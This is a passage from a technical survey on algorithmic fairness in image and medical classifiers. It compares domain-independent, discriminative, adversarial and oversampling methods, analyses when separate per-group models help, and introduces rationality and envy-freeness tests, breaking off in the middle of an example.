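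The cancellation is exact only if all classes are equally common and equally skewed. A class split evenly between the domains would get about a fivefold advantage in the multiplied odds over a class split 95 to 5. Developers whose classes are unevenly skewed may therefore still need to correct each layer for class frequencies before combining them.

Summing the scores has another consequence. If each output layer is linear, with weights w₁ and w₂ applied to the shared features f, then

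w₁·f + w₂·f = (w₁ + w₂)·f.

Developers can add the weights together once, after training, and deploy a network with a single output layer that neither receives nor estimates the domain. Domain-independent training with summed scores is therefore a disparate learning process that yields a group-blind classifier, whereas a discriminative network still estimates the group for each image. A lender barred from using sex at prediction could deploy the domain-independent network more safely than the discriminative one, though the law on using sex only in training is unsettled.

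### The CIFAR-10S experiment

To compare methods under controlled conditions, Wang and colleagues built CIFAR-10S from a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They converted some to greyscale so that five classes were 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. They tested each network on two copies of the usual test images, one in colour and one in greyscale. A network that relies on colour to predict the class will do badly on this test.

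Colour was a surprisingly harmful clue. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10S classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly, while one trained only on greyscale images got 93.0% right. The CIFAR-10S training data contained more information, but its skew taught the network to prefer the five mostly colour classes whenever it saw colour.

The table shows accuracy averaged over both copies of the test images. The results date from 2020, and every method used the same standard network, ResNet-18.

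| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 83.8% and 84.1% |
| Discriminative, without the correction | 87.3% |
| Discriminative, with the correction | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent, known domain's layer only | 88.9% |
| Domain-independent, scores of both layers summed | 92.0% |

Without the correction, the discriminative network did worse than ordinary training, so the correction accounts for its whole advantage. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain it, because Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions of five ordinary networks, with five times as many parameters in total, and reached only 90.0%. Summing the figures for the two domains worked as well as taking the larger one, because a network can easily tell colour from greyscale.

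They also compared the correction with Reducing Bias Amplification, an earlier method that adjusts a whole batch of predictions until they match a chosen distribution. This method reached 88.6% when applied to the uncorrected outputs and added only 0.1 points when applied after the correction. It also needs all the test images before it can classify any of them, so a hospital that sees patients one at a time couldn't use it.

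### Why hiding the domain did worse

Adversarial training does the opposite and tries to make the network unable to recognise the domain. A second model learns to predict the domain from the network's features, while the network learns features that make this prediction fail. On CIFAR-10S, this lowered accuracy by more than four points and only partly hid the domain. A separate classifier could identify colour from the features 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% afterwards.

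Wang and colleagues then trained a network only on colour images, so its training did not reward distinguishing colour from greyscale. A linear classifier could still use its features to tell the two apart 82% of the time. Features that are useful for recognising objects apparently carry this information anyway, so training a network to suppress it also removes some information useful for recognition. In their plots of features trained this way, the domains are mixed together, but the classes are also less clearly separated.

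Blindness can work if developers can remove the attribute cleanly. A network trained on images that had all been converted to greyscale reached 93.0% accuracy on colour images, compared with 92.4% for the best domain-independent network. But nobody can remove a person's sex or age from a photograph this way.

Oversampling, which shows the network rare combinations more often, helped only slightly. It repeats the same few images, which the network can memorise. Without random cropping and mirroring to vary the copies, accuracy was only 79.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested domains that differed more, replacing the greyscale images with pictures of similar objects from ImageNet, another photograph collection. Oversampling then scored 78.6%, below ordinary training at 79.4%, while the discriminative network reached 81.5% and the domain-independent one 83.5%.

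### Knowing the domain was not enough

The gap between the last two rows of the table matters most for deciding whether to use a sensitive attribute at prediction time. The method in the first of these rows used the true domain to choose the output layer, but it was barely better than ordinary training. Summing both layers' scores was 3.1 points more accurate than choosing one, and it needed no information about the domain at prediction time.

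The colour layer was trained on 4,750 images of each mostly colour class but only 250 of each mostly greyscale class. Wang and colleagues had already corrected its output for those frequencies, so the difference in frequency can't be the whole explanation. With so few examples, the layer probably learned poor boundaries for the rarer classes and gave inaccurate probabilities for them. The greyscale layer was trained on thousands of images of those classes, and what it learned about their shapes carries over to colour images.

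Using only the known domain's layer also made the predictions less balanced. Each class should be predicted equally often on the colour and greyscale copies of the test images. On average, 57% of the predictions for a class came from one of the two sets of copies, about the same as with ordinary training. With both layers, the figure was 50.4%.

Choosing a layer by group can still work. In the eye scans that Tan and colleagues used, where the sexes were about equally represented, separate output layers helped the worse-served sex. The colour layer's problem was a shortage of examples of particular classes. A hospital that wants to select an output layer by sex should therefore count the sick and healthy patients of each sex, not just the total numbers of men and women.

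### Faces and gender skew

An artificial link between colour and class is much simpler than a link between gender and appearance. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "bald". They trained networks to recognise every attribute except "male". On average, 80% of the images showing an attribute were of people of the same gender.

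They reported mean average precision (mAP) for 34 attributes with enough test images. This score is high when a network ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. They weighted the photographs so that men and women with an attribute counted equally.

| Method | Weighted mAP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 |
| Adversarial training | 71.9 |
| Discriminative, without the correction | 73.8 |
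| Domain-independent, known gender's layer only | 73.8 |
| Domain-independent, scores of both layers summed | 76.3 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 |

Choosing a layer by the person's known gender again did worse than summing the two layers' outputs, and here it also did worse than ordinary training. A person can be both smiling and bald, so the network estimates each attribute separately instead of dividing a total probability of 1 between them. Wang and colleagues left out prior shift correction, so the discriminative result doesn't test it.

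Domain-independent training improved 24 of the 34 attributes on the held-out validation images. Attributes more skewed towards one gender tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.71, and every attribute with a skew above 80% improved. Below that level, the harm from having fewer examples for each output layer sometimes outweighed the benefit of separation. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10S when the skew was varied.

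Oversampling did best on CelebA, although it was one of the weaker methods on CIFAR-10S. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CelebA's size, its lower skew and the similarity between photographs of men and women, which make memorising a few repeated images less of a problem. Their results therefore don't support a fixed ranking of methods, and a developer with plenty of images of every combination should try oversampling before building something more complex.

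Networks that ignore how common an attribute is in each gender score higher on the weighted measure. The methods might rank differently on ordinary photographs, in which bald people are mostly men.

### Replications with more and less data

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022) reproduced the main result in *Bias Mimicking*. On CIFAR-10S, they measured 88.7% for ordinary training and 92.1% for domain-independent training, almost exactly the original figures. They also tested alternatives that need less computation and that earlier comparisons had left out, including undersampling. This method discards images in each round of training until every combination of class and group is equally common.

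The table shows accuracy on the combinations that were rare in training. In the two UTKFace tasks, the network predicts gender from a face, and gender correlates with age or race in the training data.

| Task | Ordinary | Domain-independent | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, skewed by age | 47.1% | 58.8% | 69.8% |
| UTKFace, skewed by race | 80.8% | 90.9% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, blond hair, skewed by gender | 66.3% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
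| CIFAR-10S | 82.8% | 91.9% | 83.7% |

Domain-independent training beat ordinary training on all four tasks, but undersampling did better on two of them and needs no change to the network. Its result on the first task varied a lot between runs. Qraitem and colleagues' proposed method, which discards images more selectively, averaged 87.0% across the tasks, compared with 81.9% for domain-independent training.

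The difference between Wang and colleagues' two methods is much clearer on small data sets. Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S. That left 250 images per class, about a dozen of them of the rarer kind. Ordinary training scored 41.6%, and the discriminative network scored 41.4% even with the correction, so its advantage had disappeared. With a dozen examples, a network can hardly learn accurate probabilities for a rare combination, and the correction magnifies the errors.

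Domain-independent training still worked, reaching 58.8% with summed scores and 48.5% with only the known domain's layer. This fits the idea that summing cancels biases without needing accurate probabilities. Mazumder and colleagues raised the result to 65.9% by adding two general techniques for learning from few images. They trained the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, then trained a second network on both the first network's predictions and the labels.

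On 5% of CelebA, the differences were small. Domain-independent training scored 65.7, ordinary training 65.3 and the discriminative network 64.7. The large gains on the small version of CIFAR-10S may therefore be due more to its extreme, artificial skew than to its small size.

### Reading facial expressions

Both methods have much less to correct when groups are only mildly unbalanced. *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias in Facial Expression and Action Unit* (Churamani, Kara and Gunes, 2021) tested them on about 15,000 photographs labelled with seven expressions, such as happiness and fear. Women appeared in 56% of the images used. Fairness here is the lower group accuracy divided by the higher, so 1 means equal accuracy.

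| Method | Men | Women | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.4% | 74.6% | 0.944 |
| Discriminative | 69.9% | 72.2% | 0.968 |
| Domain-independent | 69.8% | 74.4% | 0.938 |
| Extra weight on rarer groups | 71.6% | 75.0% | 0.955 |

The discriminative network looks the fairest of the four, but it narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy for both sexes, slightly for men and by more than two points for women. Of the three remedies, only giving more weight to rarer groups in training helped both sexes. The description of the discriminative network mentions a new output layer but no correction at prediction, so this result may be another test of the uncorrected version.

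Fairness results by race depended on the training images. *Towards Fair Affective Robotics* (Kara, Churamani and Gunes, 2021) reports results on the same photographs, about three-quarters of which showed white people. Ordinary training had a fairness score of 0.925, compared with 0.985 for the discriminative network and 0.989 for the domain-independent one. Adding mirrored copies of the images to the training data closed most of this gap, raising the score for ordinary training to 0.974. With the mirrored copies, the discriminative network scored 0.976 and the domain-independent one 0.965.

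Kara and colleagues also point out that developers must know the groups before they design the network, because each group needs its own outputs. A hospital that began with two age bands and later wanted five would have to change the output layers and retrain them.

### Medical images

Domain-independent training has a weaker record in medicine. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten other methods on ten medical image data sets, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They trained more than 7,000 models and ranked the methods on each combination of data set and sensitive attribute, with 1 as the best rank.

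| Average rank out of 11 | Ordinary | Domain-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 4.63 | 6.72 |
| AUC of the worst-served group | 5.12 | 7.10 |
| Gap between groups | 5.64 | 6.48 |

No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. Domain-independent training also ranked behind ordinary training when the researchers trained models on one collection and tested them on another of the same kind. Its average rank for overall AUC was 5.75, against 3.81 for ordinary training.

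Domain-independent training left the AUC for the worse-served sex at 0.88 on CheXpert, a collection of over 220,000 chest X-rays, probably because sex was almost unrelated to the diagnosis. Some abnormality appeared in 90.1% of the men's images and 89.8% of the women's, so there was almost no correlation to remove. The gains on CIFAR-10S and CelebA had come from large skews in the data.

Small groups explain some of the harm. Splitting CheXpert patients into five age groups left under 1% of the images in the youngest, and the worst-served group's AUC fell from 0.784 with ordinary training to 0.591. Oversampling did almost as badly, at 0.612, so the separate output layers may not be the only cause. In predicting heart disease from abdominal scans, where fewer than 6% of either sex were ill, the worse-served sex's AUC fell from 0.689 to 0.561. The method helped in some cases, such as on eye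 scans, where the worse-served age group's AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.968, but that collection has only 384 scans.

Zong and colleagues found a simpler way to help the worst-served group. Developers normally train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead kept the version that did best for the worst-served group, as long as no other version was better for every group. This significantly raised that group's AUC without significantly lowering the overall AUC. The method needs group labels for the images used to compare versions, but it doesn't need a new architecture or the sensitive attribute at prediction time.

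### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons still find domain-independent training competitive on data with strong artificial correlations. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) tested twelve methods on three such datasets and reported accuracy for the combination of class and group where it was lowest.

| Data set | Correlation in training | Domain-independent | Best of the twelve |
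|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 90% with gender | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| Waterbirds | 95% with land or water background | 91.6% | 95.9% |
| UrbanCars | 95% with background and a nearby object | 86.1% | 86.1% |

The method ranked first on UrbanCars, where two misleading clues occur together and several other methods performed very poorly. On Waterbirds, seven methods did better, including some that need no group labels in training. Developers without those labels therefore lose less than the earlier comparisons suggested.

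The exact order may not be reliable. Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the largest errors, scored only 48.9% on CelebA here, while Qraitem and colleagues had measured 89.4% for it on the rare combinations in a similar task. Such a large gap probably comes from differences in the settings. Sarridis and colleagues also describe domain-independent training as using only the output layer of the image's own domain and do not mention summing the scores. If they tested it that way, their figures may understate how well it can perform.

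Research on hiding the attribute has also continued, despite the poor results of adversarial training in 2020. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, a 2026 study, trains a network to separate disease features from demographic features. It reports much smaller gaps between groups and largely preserves diagnostic accuracy. A classifier could still predict three demographic attributes from the disease features with accuracies of 69%, 83% and 59%, the lowest of the methods compared. Judging how much demographic information remains requires knowing the group sizes, since always guessing the largest group can also score well.

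## When separate models help

In the experiments described so far, separate models helped some groups and harmed others. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind domain discriminative training) first analyze what groups can gain from their own models with unlimited data, then how limited data changes the results.

### Two ways in which groups can differ

A group's *feature distribution* describes how common each set of features is among its members. In the hospital example, it covers what women's X-rays look like, whether or not the women are ill. A group's *labelling function* gives the true risk for each set of features:

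y_a(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

Suppose 60% of men with a faint shadow on their X-ray have pneumonia, but only 30% of women with one do. The labelling functions then differ for X-rays with that shadow. If the shadow is also rarer in women, the feature distributions differ too. Either difference can produce different base rates, so the hospital can't tell from a gap in base rates alone which kind of difference it has.

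### The benefit of splitting

Wang and colleagues mainly measure a model's loss for a group by the average distance between its predictions and the true risks:

L_a(h) = E[ |h(X) − y_a(X)| given A = a ].

The measure leaves out mistakes that no model could avoid, so a model that always returned the true risk would have a loss of zero even though it could not identify which patients were ill.

The *benefit of splitting* compares the worst-off group's loss under two designs:

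min_h max_a L_a(h) − max_a min_h L_a(h).

The first term uses the group-blind classifier with the highest worst-group performance. The second uses the best separate model for each group.

With unlimited data and no restriction on the models, the best separate model for each group, including the worst-off, is at least as good as the group-blind classifier, because the group can always use a copy of that classifier as its own model.

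For example, suppose that men and women have the same feature distribution, but the true risk is 0.9 for every man and 0.3 for every woman. Separate models predict 0.9 and 0.3, with no loss. A group-blind classifier must give the same number to a man and a woman with the same X-ray. Its worst error is smallest when it predicts 0.6, which is off by 0.3 for both, since any other number is further from one of the two risks. The benefit of splitting is therefore 0.3.

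Whether this changes any decisions depends on the threshold. If the hospital flags patients above a risk of 0.5, a model that predicts 0.6 for everyone flags all of them, which is wrong for 70% of the women. The women's own model flags none of them and is wrong for 30%. If the threshold is 0.2, both designs flag everyone for a second look, even though the separate models estimate risk more accurately.

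### Three limiting cases

If the groups have the same labelling function, training separate models has no benefit, because one model can use that function for everyone. This is true even if one group is ill much more often. For example, older patients may have more pneumonia, while any given X-ray implies the same risk at every age.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the groups' error rates can still differ in this case. If older patients' X-rays are often ambiguous and younger patients' are usually clear, even the best possible model will make more mistakes about older patients, and a separate model for them would make just as many. A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence that separate models would help.

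If the groups have the same feature distribution, the benefit of separate models is exactly half the average disagreement between the groups' labelling functions. For any X-ray, the distances from a group-blind prediction to the two groups' true risks add up to at least the gap between those risks. Averaged over all X-rays, the two groups' losses therefore add up to at least the average disagreement, so at least one group's loss is half of that or more. A model that always predicts the midpoint between the two risks gives each group a loss of exactly half the average disagreement.

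Separate models again bring no benefit when the groups' features do not overlap. If men's X-rays can always be told apart from women's, a group-blind classifier can apply the right labelling function to each.

Splitting therefore helps most when the groups look alike but the same features imply different risks.

### Between the extremes

Most groups overlap partly. Wang and colleagues measure the overlap by the total variation distance, or TV, which is 0 if the feature distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When the groups are equally large, the best possible guess of a person's group from their features is right with probability (1 + TV) / 2. The main upper bound is

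benefit of splitting ≤ √(average squared disagreement) × √(1 − TV).

The benefit also never exceeds half the average disagreement in the group where that average is higher. The lower bound is half the average disagreement minus a penalty that grows as the feature distributions become more different. Wang and colleagues prove similar bounds for other common losses.

The upper bound can be far higher than the actual benefit. Wang and colleagues also derive an exact expression for the benefit. When the labelling functions disagree by the same amount everywhere and neither group is easier to recognise than the other, it reduces to the disagreement multiplied by the error rate of the best guess of a person's group. The table shows the result for the risks of 0.9 and 0.3, using the accuracies from the earlier example in which many features each differ slightly between two groups.

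| Best guess of the group is right | Upper bound on the benefit | Exact benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 54% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 84% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

A shorter version of the analysis, by Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, includes a formula for what one group loses when a group-blind classifier serves the other well. If the first group's average squared error is e, the second group's is at least

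(average disagreement − B√e)²,

as long as e is small enough for the difference to be positive. B is 1 if the feature distributions are the same and larger if they differ. In the example with identical distributions, predicting 0.8 for everyone gives men a squared error of 0.01. Women's squared error must then be at least (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, and it is exactly that. Collecting more data or training a larger group-blind model can't remove this conflict.

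### The share of the minority

An institution might care about the average loss over all its patients instead of the worst-off group's loss. By that measure, the benefit of splitting is at most the minority's share of the population times the disagreement averaged over its members. The benefit reaches this limit when the groups have the same feature distribution.

Suppose women make up 10% of patients in the example with risks of 0.9 and 0.3. The group-blind classifier with the lowest average loss predicts 0.9 for everyone, because most patients are men.

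| Design | Men's loss | Women's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, lowest average loss | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Group-blind, best for the worst-off group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Separate models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting lowers the average loss by only 0.06, so a hospital that looked only at the average might keep a single model, even though that model's predictions for women are off by 0.6. For this reason, Wang and colleagues prefer to look at the worst-off group's loss.

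The middle row also helps developers interpret an experiment. An ordinary pooled classifier is closer to the first row than to the middle one. Replacing it with separate models lowers women's loss by 0.6, but giving women more weight when training the pooled classifier would have achieved half of that, though at men's expense. The benefit of splitting, as defined, includes only the other half.

### Estimating the benefit for false alarms and missed cases

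A hospital may care more about false positive and false negative rates than about average loss. Wang and colleagues call the larger of a group's two rates its false error rate. By this measure, the benefit of splitting is how much separate models can lower the higher of the two groups' false error rates.

Calculating the benefit directly would mean searching through every possible classifier. Wang and colleagues prove that developers can instead search for four weights that add up to 1, one for each kind of mistake in each group. For any choice of weights, the best group-blind classifier flags an X-ray if the weighted risk of a missed case is higher than that of a false alarm. The weights that make the remaining weighted error as large as possible give the first term of the benefit. A similar search with two weights per group gives the second term.

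These calculations need three auxiliary classifiers. The first estimates the probability that an X-ray shows a woman. The other two estimate the risk of pneumonia, one trained only on men's X-rays and the other only on women's. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeatedly increases the weight on the mistakes that are currently most common. It can compare group-blind and separate classifiers without training them.

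Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with 10,000 people per group, where the true benefit of separate models was known. The algorithm recovered that benefit when they supplied the true probabilities. When it used trained auxiliary classifiers, its estimate was less exact, but still closer than the estimate from training both designs and comparing their error rates. The test favoured the algorithm, however, because a straight line separated positive from negative cases in each group, and simple auxiliary classifiers can learn such a line. A hospital with few female pneumonia patients may get a poorly calibrated model of women's risk, and therefore a poor estimate of the benefit.

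### Simple models have more to gain

Developers usually choose from a limited family of models, such as logistic regressions. With unlimited data, training a separate model for each group still cannot hurt, and under this limit it can help even if the groups' features barely overlap.

An example from Wang and colleagues can be recast as a blood test with invented numbers. Group A's results cluster tightly around 10, and those above 10 are ill. Group B's cluster around 20, and those below 20 are ill. A rule with a single shared cutoff misclassifies about half of one group, so splitting has a benefit of 1/2. A shared rule that flags results between 10 and 20 classifies almost everyone in both groups correctly, so splitting has almost no benefit.

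For a given model family, the benefit is at most the average disagreement between the two groups' best models. It is at least half that disagreement, minus the TV distance, minus three times the average loss of the separate models. This lower bound is informative only if the groups look very similar and their own models are nearly perfect. With a disagreement of 0.6, a TV distance of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.05, the benefit could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. If the TV distance is 0.2 instead, the lower bound is negative and therefore useless.

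Larger neural networks behave more like unrestricted models. Wang and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer. The penalty for limited flexibility shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of hidden units. A hospital that uses a short scoring formula may therefore gain more from separate versions for each group than a hospital that uses a large network.

These results compare separate models with a group-blind model, whereas the cost of coupling lets the single model use the group as an input.

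### Too little data

With limited data, splitting can hurt performance, because a model trained on a small group may learn patterns that appear in the sample by chance. Wang and colleagues extend their bounds on the benefit of splitting to this case by adding a margin of error, which is larger for more flexible models and smaller when the smaller group has more data.

The margin is too wide to guide a decision. For a linear classifier with 20 features and 8,000 people in the smaller group, it is about 0.96 at 95% confidence, and the benefit can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take more than a million people in each group. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) explain in *To Pool or Not To Pool* that such bounds have to hold for the worst possible data, and they derive tighter ones from the actual sample.

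Their analysis also explains why pooling protects small groups from overfitting. A pooled classifier has to fit everyone, which rules out many models that would fit a small group's data only by chance. One simulation had 10,000 people in three groups, with 500 in the smallest. They measured how well the available models could fit pure noise in the smallest group's data. Requiring the model to fit the other groups too reduced this measure from 0.183 to 0.135. For the largest group, it barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.046.

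In another simulation, three groups made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data, and the features had similar but not identical effects in each. The pooled classifier almost always did better than separate models for the two smaller groups. A separate model did better for the smallest group only at the largest sample size, when the group had about 1,638 members. Cousins and colleagues designed the simulation to show the advantage of pooling, so 1,638 is not a general threshold. If the features had opposite effects in different groups, separate models would need far fewer people to do better.

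Using several attributes worsens the shortage of data for each group. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) notes that k yes-or-no attributes create 2^k groups. With five attributes, 8,000 patients are split into 32 groups that average 250 people. Smaller groups also make it harder to test whether separate models help.

### Forty data sets

Wang and colleagues compared the theory with results on 40 data sets from OpenML. Like Dwork and colleagues, they used the first yes-or-no feature as a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. Every group had between 8,000 and 10,000 members, so that a shortage of data would have little effect.

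For each data set, they trained a separate logistic regression for each group and a single group-blind one, chosen to perform as well as possible for the worse-served group. They measured how much the two groups' models disagreed, and estimated the TV distance by training a small neural network to predict the group. They repeated the comparison with decision trees at most seven levels deep.

| Separate models | Feature distributions | Benefit of splitting |
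|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar or different | Small on every data set |
| Different | Similar | Large, on two data sets |
| Different | Different | Noticeable with logistic regression; sometimes small with trees |

The results fit the theory, including the prediction that more flexible models gain less when the feature distributions differ. But only two data sets fell into the category where the lower bound implies a large benefit, so the evidence for that part is thin. The stand-in attributes also provide little evidence of how often sex or race would produce such a pattern. The first row is the most useful in practice because developers can easily check whether two separately trained models give almost everyone the same prediction. If they do, there is little reason to deploy both.

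### Subgroup separability

For medical images, *subgroup separability*, the ease with which a model can infer a person's group from the image, is a good indicator of whether a pooled classifier can replace separate models. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured it for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute by training networks to predict the group. The AUC ranged from 0.642 to 0.986.

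| Attribute | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Photographs of the back of the eye | 0.642 |
| Sex | Skin images | 0.723 |
| Age, under 60 or older | Skin images | 0.803 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | Skin images | 0.891 |
| Age, under 60 or older | Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.930 |
| Race, White or non-White | Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.951 |
| Sex | Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.986 |

The lowest figure comes from the smallest collection, so a network trained on more images might do better.

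Separability matters because the best group-blind estimate of risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, write it as

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) × P(a | x).

If the risk is 0.9 for men and 0.3 for women, a single model predicts 0.89 for an image that is 98% likely to be a man's, almost the same as a men's model would. It predicts 0.66 for an image that is only 60% likely to be a man's. Separate models would therefore add very little on the first image but a lot on the second.

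Jones and colleagues tested whether diagnostic networks use this group information. They changed 25% of the positive diagnoses in one group to negative and trained networks on the altered data. When the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy on correctly labelled test images did not fall significantly for either group. As this AUC increased, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected. This suggests that the networks had learned a separate pattern for each group without being given the group attribute.

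Those networks may also have the main drawback of separate models. When Jones and colleagues mislabelled women's MIMIC X-rays, accuracy fell significantly for men too. They suspect that the network had in effect split the data by sex, leaving fewer examples for each pattern.

Separability matters in a different way if the hospital also wants equal true positive rates. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) show that under such constraints, the extra loss from not using the group comes from errors in predicting it. If the constraint is very strict, this loss can be so large that the predictions are of little use.

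### Whether a group needs its own data

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how far apart two groups are in the model's features when they have the same diagnosis, which is narrower than separability.

They proved that if this distance is at most ε, changing the mix of groups used to train the last layer can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. To test this, they kept the number of training images fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of its training images came from older patients. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if none of its training images came from that source.

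The distance predicted these effects better than the group's size or initial accuracy did, and it was usually larger between types of image than between demographic groups. When two large radiology models were adapted, balancing the training images by sex or race had little effect, while balancing them by view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

Alloula and colleagues did not test separate models, but their results are relevant. If a model can learn to diagnose women as well from images of men as from images of women, a separate model for women would benefit little from specializing and would be trained without the images of men. A hospital might then gain more from separate models for different X-ray views than from separate models for men and women.

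### When one group's records are wrong

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as true. Suppose that men and women with a certain X-ray both have an 80% risk of pneumonia, but doctors missed a quarter of the women's cases. The women's recorded risk is then 60%. If the feature distributions are the same, the best group-blind prediction is 70%, and splitting appears to have a benefit of 0.1. But compared with the true risk of 80%, the women's own model is off by 20 percentage points and the group-blind model by 10, so splitting would double the error for women.

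The experiment with altered diagnoses supports the same conclusion, since the mislabelled groups were harmed most where the networks could separate them. Jones and Glocker describe how such a difference in labelling might arise when software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works better in one language than in another. They argue that the data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from the way the records were made, so developers have to ask the people who made the diagnoses.

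### Matching the design to the difference

How separate the models need to be also depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish a disease that is more common in one group but looks the same in both from one that is equally common but looks different. Using the group should improve predictions in both cases, but the first does not require separate models. Suppose pneumonia looks the same in both sexes but affects 20% of men and 10% of women. A man's odds are then always 2.25 times those of a woman with the same X-ray, so an X-ray that implies a 50% risk for a man implies 31% for a woman. A logistic regression with sex as an extra input can learn this adjustment from everyone's data.

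| What the developers find | Expected effect of separate models |
|---|---|
| The same features imply the same risk in both groups | No benefit, and less data for each model |
| Risks differ only because of base rates | Little beyond what one adjustment per group achieves |
| Groups look alike, but features mean different things | Largest benefit, if each group has enough data |
| Risks differ, the group is easy to infer, and the model is flexible | Small benefit |
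| Risks differ, the group is easy to infer, and the model is simple | Anything from none to large |
| One group has few cases | Possible harm to that group, unless its pattern is very different |
| One group's outcomes are less accurately recorded | Apparent benefit that may hide harm |

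## Testing whether any group is made worse off

Knowing how groups differ helps developers guess whether using a sensitive attribute will improve predictions, but they have to test the finished classifier to find out whether it harms any group. The usual test compares each group's model with the other models that group could have been given.

### Rationality and envy-freeness

Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h for group g, among everyone the hospital might see and not only the patients in its records. The pooled classifier is h₀, and h_g is the model assigned to group g. Ustun and colleagues set two conditions. *Rationality* requires each group's assigned model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled classifier:

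R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g.

*Envy-freeness* requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model:

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for every pair of groups g and k.

If the pooled classifier misclassifies 11% of women and the women's model misclassifies 12%, rationality fails. If the men's model would misclassify only 10% of women, envy-freeness fails too. The conditions also apply to a single model that takes the group as an input. In that case, h_k is the model with k entered as the person's group. A pooled classifier meets both conditions because everyone has the same model.

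The idea comes from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) applied it to groups in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. Under their "preferred treatment", each group receives at least as many beneficial outcomes, such as loans, from its own classifier as it would from any other group's. Under "preferred impact", each group receives at least as many as it would from a classifier that equalises the rate of beneficial outcomes across groups.

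Ustun and colleagues measured accuracy instead of beneficial outcomes and replaced the equalising classifier with the pooled one. The choice between the two versions depends on what people want from the prediction. The accuracy version suits diagnosis better than lending, because a healthy patient does not want to be flagged for pneumonia, whereas a borrower who will default still wants the loan.

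### Why the conditions matter for honest reporting

Suppose patients enter their sex and age on a form, and the hospital uses the pooled classifier for anyone who leaves the questions blank. A patient who gives a false answer gets another group's model. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) point out in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that if rationality and envy-freeness both hold, answering truthfully gives each patient the lowest expected error, judging only by their group. Some group would do better to leave the form blank if rationality fails, or to lie if envy-freeness fails.

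This argument assumes that people want an accurate prediction. A patient hoping for a place on a treatment programme may prefer a high risk score to a correct one, and so would have a reason to lie even if both conditions held. The argument also assumes that people can leave the question blank and still get a prediction, which opt-in systems allow but many forms do not.

An incentive to be honest is also not the same as consent. A patient with HIV might reasonably decide that a slightly better prediction is not worth disclosing the infection. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore treat the two conditions as minimum requirements.

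### How a better average hides harm

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two logistic regressions to screen 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. One did not use sex or age group, and the other used them as extra inputs. The table gives their error rates on the training data.

| Group | Patients | Pooled | With sex and age group |
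|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

A developer looking only at the bottom row would adopt the second model, although it is less accurate for women over 60 and men under 30. The increase in error affects few people: 2.6 percentage points among 123 women is about three patients, and 2.8 points among 49 men is one or two. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the harm also appears on test data.

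They explain one cause with an invented example that has four groups and no other features. In each group, everyone has the same outcome.

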